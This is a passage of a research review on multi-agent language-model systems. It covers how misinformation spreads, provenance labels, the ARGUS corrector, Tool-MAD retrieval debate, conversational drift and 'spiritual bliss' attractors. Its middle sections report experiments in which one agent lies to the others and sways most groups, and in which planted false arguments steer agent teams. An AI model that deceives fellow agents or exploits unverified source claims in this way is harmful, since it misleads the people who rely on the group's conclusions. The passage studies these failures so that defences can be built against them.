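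The missing information is provenance, the record of where a claim originated and who passed it on. In Marta's case, each of the four messages would carry a label tracing it to the same forum post, so software could count the post once. If the post later proved false, the software could also find everything that depended on it, much as the claim map of He and colleagues does within a single conversation.

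Access to the original material doesn't replace a record of how agents reached a conclusion. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read the same feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, whether they decided by majority vote or a judge with access to the original material decided for them. The paper suggests recording which fragments support a conclusion and which connections an agent has added. Every fragment can be true while the link between them is a guess, and once several summaries have repeated the guess, a later agent may take it for an established fact.

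The record of where evidence came from also has to be reliable. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing confirms the claim. An agent that writes "according to the inspection record" may therefore gain unearned influence. It would be safer for the software that passes messages between agents to attach the source labels, since it can log which document an agent opened.

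Provenance shows only that two claims share a source, or that they don't. It can't show whether the source is honest.

### One false witness among five

In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single dishonest source. They wrote 120 stories in which an object moves between containers while five agents each see part of what happens. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle, then back to the pantry. Two agents, Hannah and Lucas, see the last move. No agent sees all three moves, but the agents can work out where the turnip ends up by pooling what they know.

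The agents exchanged testimony, discussed the question in three public rounds, and voted privately after each round. All five agents on a team ran on the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5. Every team played each story twice. In the honest version, all five agents reported what they had seen. In the other, one of the two agents that knew the final location defended a false location. Hannah, for example, claimed that the turnip had gone back into the bottle afterwards.

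The table shows the final votes of the other four agents, with three votes needed for a majority:

| Result of 360 discussions in each version | All agents honest | One deceiver |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the deceiver's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No agreement, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

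About 85% of the final gap between the honest and deceptive versions was already present when the agents voted after reading one another's testimony, before any discussion. Discussion then strengthened whatever direction the group had taken, raising the share of true majorities by 10.8 points in the honest version and the share of false majorities by 15.8 points in the deceptive one.

The agents had the true evidence, because Lucas still reported what he had seen. The three agents that hadn't seen the last move mentioned his testimony about as often as Hannah's, but in the deceptive version they endorsed Hannah's false location in 70.7% of their statements and Lucas's in 25.4%. Truthful reports from other agents may have helped the lie. Mason had last seen the turnip in the bottle and said so. He would have said this whether or not the turnip later returned to the bottle, so his report has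 a likelihood ratio of 1, even though it seems to support Hannah's.

Labelling the sources did not prevent any of this. The shared testimony board showed whether an agent had seen a move or only heard about it, and the second-round instructions included checking whether sources were independent. But the deceiver's false report was labelled as a direct observation, so better labels would not have exposed it. The researchers set GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 to low reasoning effort and turned DeepSeek's reasoning off, so more reasoning might have exposed the false report.

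The fall from 72.5% to 14.2% also overstates how badly the agents did. Yan and colleagues checked that exactly two accounts fitted the evidence in each deceptive story, assuming at most one agent was unreliable. Either the deceiver was lying or the honest witness was wrong. An agent that hadn't seen the last move had little basis for choosing between them, so "unknown" was a sound answer. The agents failed in the 43.3% of discussions where the group settled on the lie.

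### After the deceiver leaves

Yan and colleagues found that removing a deceptive agent from a group of GPT-5.5 agents did little to help the others reach the truth if its false testimony remained. In their test, the key agent submitted its testimony and left before the discussion started. The other four agents reached the truth in 93 of 120 stories when it left no relevant testimony, but in only 37 when it left false testimony, which was close to the result when the deceiver stayed throughout. In the last round, 273 honest agents still referred to the false testimony, and 197 of them accepted the location it supported.

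The lie persisted because it stayed in the record and honest agents kept passing it on. Similarly, in Shnaidman's tests with a single model, a user's pressure kept distorting answers after the user stopped applying it. In a team of agents, the operator would have to delete the false testimony and every message derived from it, which is another use for a provenance record.

The researchers also added three observers that had not seen any of the story and could read only the public record. When the observers judged a finished discussion, they reached a true majority in 32 runs and a false majority in 18, compared with 31 and 51 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussion instead, false majorities in the whole group fell by 90%, but true majorities also became rarer.

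Yan and colleagues conclude that observers buffer the risk without correcting the error. That is a fair description, but they could hardly have corrected it from the public record alone, and nobody in the experiment could open the pantry and look. New observers can stop a group from becoming certain of something false, but the group needs outside evidence to get the right answer, and the study never supplied any.

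### Sending in a corrector

Li, Mi and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems*, put corrections into the agents' messages. They wrote 108 realistic tasks, each with several plausible but false arguments that could derail it. They fed these arguments to a team of agents through one agent's instructions, one agent's tools, or a document collection that all the agents shared.

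Their defence, ARGUS, uses a corrective agent that reads messages on their way from one agent to another. It works in a loop:

1. At the start, it watches the channels that connect the most agents by the shortest routes.
2. It goes through each message sentence by sentence and compares the claims with what its own model knows.
3. If it finds an error, it rewrites the message with an explanation meant to persuade the recipient.
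4. It guesses what the false information is trying to achieve, and in the next round it moves to the channels whose messages best fit that guess.

A language model scored the final output from 0 to 10 for how far it served the purpose of the false information. These are averages over four models and the three ways of feeding in the arguments:

| Condition | Influence of the false information | Tasks completed |
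|---|---|---|
| No false information | 1.3 | 87% |
| False information, no defence | 4.7 | 71% |
| Agents told to re-examine what they read | 4.4 | 72% |
| ARGUS | 3.4 | 78% |

ARGUS reduced the influence score by about 28% and recovered 7 of the 17 percentage points of lost success. The paper's abstract gives the improvement in task success as 10.33%, which seems to be a relative figure. The introduction gives the reduction in influence as 38%, which matches the share of the added influence that ARGUS removed. More than half of the harm remained by any of these measures.

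Li and colleagues found that where and how often a corrector intervened mattered much more than whether it was given the correct facts. Providing the facts lowered the average influence score only from 3.4 to 3.2. The score was 4.3 when the corrector couldn't move between channels and 4.4 without repeated corrections, not far below the score with no defence. The benefit of repeating corrections agrees with Luthra's finding that models resume affirming a delusion a few turns after a single intervention.

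Li and colleagues defined misinformation as statements that contradict what a model learned in training, so the corrector had usually learned the right answer already. The result may not hold for private theories such as Marta's rule, which the corrector would not have learned. Li and colleagues acknowledge that information which changes over time would need other defences. They used models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, and a current model might correct more errors or accept fewer of them.

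### Debating with new evidence each round

A corrector that lacks the relevant knowledge can look it up. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) builds retrieval into a debate between two agents. Both receive a claim and decide whether evidence supports it, refutes it or is insufficient. One searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the web. After each round, each agent reads its opponent's answer, may rewrite its query, and fetches three documents for its next answer.

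The debate ends early if the two agents agree and their answers pass two automatic tests. One test measures the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved documents support, and the other measures whether the answer addresses the question. If the debate hasn't ended after three rounds, a judge model decides.

Jeong and colleagues compared this with other methods on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets. The figures are average percentages of correct verdicts:

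| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| Debate without retrieval | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| Debate with documents fetched once, at the start | 68.0 | 56.5 |
| Tool-MAD | 71.0 | 74.0 |

Debate without outside evidence raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about 6 points but lowered Llama's by more than 12. When two agents have no new information, they can persuade each other to abandon a correct answer as well as to adopt one.

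It is less clear how much the repeated retrieval contributes. With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD scored 18 points higher than debate without retrieval, and documents fetched once account for 15 of those points. The other 3 could be due to chance, since each dataset's score has a margin of error of about 6 points. With Llama, Tool-MAD scored 17.5 points higher than one-time retrieval, which is much harder to attribute to chance, but the two systems also differ in other ways. When Jeong and colleagues stopped GPT-4o-mini from rewriting its queries and left the rest of Tool-MAD unchanged, accuracy fell by at most 2.5 points on any dataset.

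Rewriting queries can still make the difference for a particular claim. In one debate about how many runs the baseball player Mel Ott batted in over his career, early queries found only single-season figures. A later query for the career total found the answer, 1,860.

The agents' use of different sources seems to matter more. With GPT-4o-mini, a debater that searched Wikipedia and an opponent with no tool averaged 61.1%. The average rose to 63.3% when the opponent could also search Wikipedia, and to 71.0% when it could search the web instead. Jeong and colleagues explain that agents with the same tool tend to fetch overlapping documents. This is related to double counting, because a second agent helps little if it brings the same evidence again.

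The test checks whether documents support an answer, not whether the documents are true. If both searches returned pages that copied the same rumour, the agents could agree, pass the test and stop. The experiment included no planted lies and no agents that had spent weeks defending the claim. On one dataset, accuracy fell slightly when the debate continued into a fourth round, so more discussion isn't always better, even when every round brings new documents.

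### Whether drift levels off

Yan and colleagues found that discussion moved a group further in the direction it had already taken. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that drift tends to settle at a stable level, at least in short conversations with a fixed goal. If drift instead grew without limit, every long conversation between agents would eventually go wrong.

They compared a model's behaviour with that of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. At each turn, both models assign a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If *q* stands for the tested model's probabilities and *p* for GPT-4.1's, the distance between them is:

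D = Σ q × log(q/p)

The sum is over all possible continuations. D is zero when the two models agree completely, so it measures how far one model is from the other rather than how accurate either model is.

In one task, models rewrote a passage under strict rules for eight turns while the instructions pushed them to break those rules, for example by adding a personal anecdote. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. The distance moved up and down but didn't keep growing. Dongre and colleagues then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

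change in D = a + bD

If *b* is negative, a large distance tends to shrink, and the distance stops changing on average at −a/b. For Llama-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which puts the stable level at about 20.4.

The researchers are generous in interpreting the negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. If the distance at each turn were a random draw around a fixed average, the slope would be about −1, and for Llama-3.1-70B it was −1.05. The data show that drift didn't grow uncontrollably within a few turns, but not what happens after a thousand messages.

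Dongre and colleagues also interrupted the customer conversations at the fourth and seventh turns with a reminder of the goal. Reminders lowered the average distance from GPT-4.1 by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's score for staying on task from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. With reminders, the estimated stable level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B. Either change may be noise because the conversations had so few turns.

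A reminder restates the goal without adding outside facts. It helps an agent that has forgotten its task, and Marta's team might benefit from one if it began recommending tickets instead of examining the machine. But even if the team remembered its task, it could count one forum post four times and wrongly conclude that the machine is faulty. The inspection record would correct that error only if someone retrieved it and the final agent weighed it properly. Dongre and colleagues name retrieval as an intervention for others to study.

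Drift can also stop at a bad level, as when a user has been certain for months that he has overturned physics.

### Conversations with nothing to check

The experiments described so far all gave the agents a task with a right answer or at least a fixed goal. Models behave differently when researchers let them talk without an assigned topic. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that pairs of its Claude models tended to drift into spiritual language, a pattern that researchers now call the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

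Other companies' models do this too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) used a judge model to sort open-ended dialogues into six phases, the last two being spiritual or meditative agreement and compression into symbols. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B all reached these two phases in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. In the terms of *Drift No More?*, they had settled at a stable but very strange level.

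Giving models a subject to argue about doesn't remove such tendencies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had seven models debate 20 controversial topics. Models that debated copies of themselves settled into habits characteristic of the model, whatever the topic. In mixed pairs, some models influenced their partners more than others. Claude Haiku's partners took up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was especially easy to influence. A model added as an independent critic might therefore come to sound like the model it was supposed to criticise.

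Outside evidence is of little use in the spiritual conversations. If two models agree that all things are one, any document a search could return would be equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio would be 1. When both participants are models, there may also be nobody who has formed a false belief.

It is unclear whether search tools or retrieved documents would keep such a conversation from drifting. If they did, it would probably be by changing the subject, since a news article gives the models something else to discuss without refuting anything they have written. A reminder could do the same if the models had a goal to return to, but they don't have one in open-ended conversation.

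Evidence can help once the conversation produces a claim about the world. For instance, if two agents agreed that they had sent a message to their developers, the software's log would show whether it had been sent.
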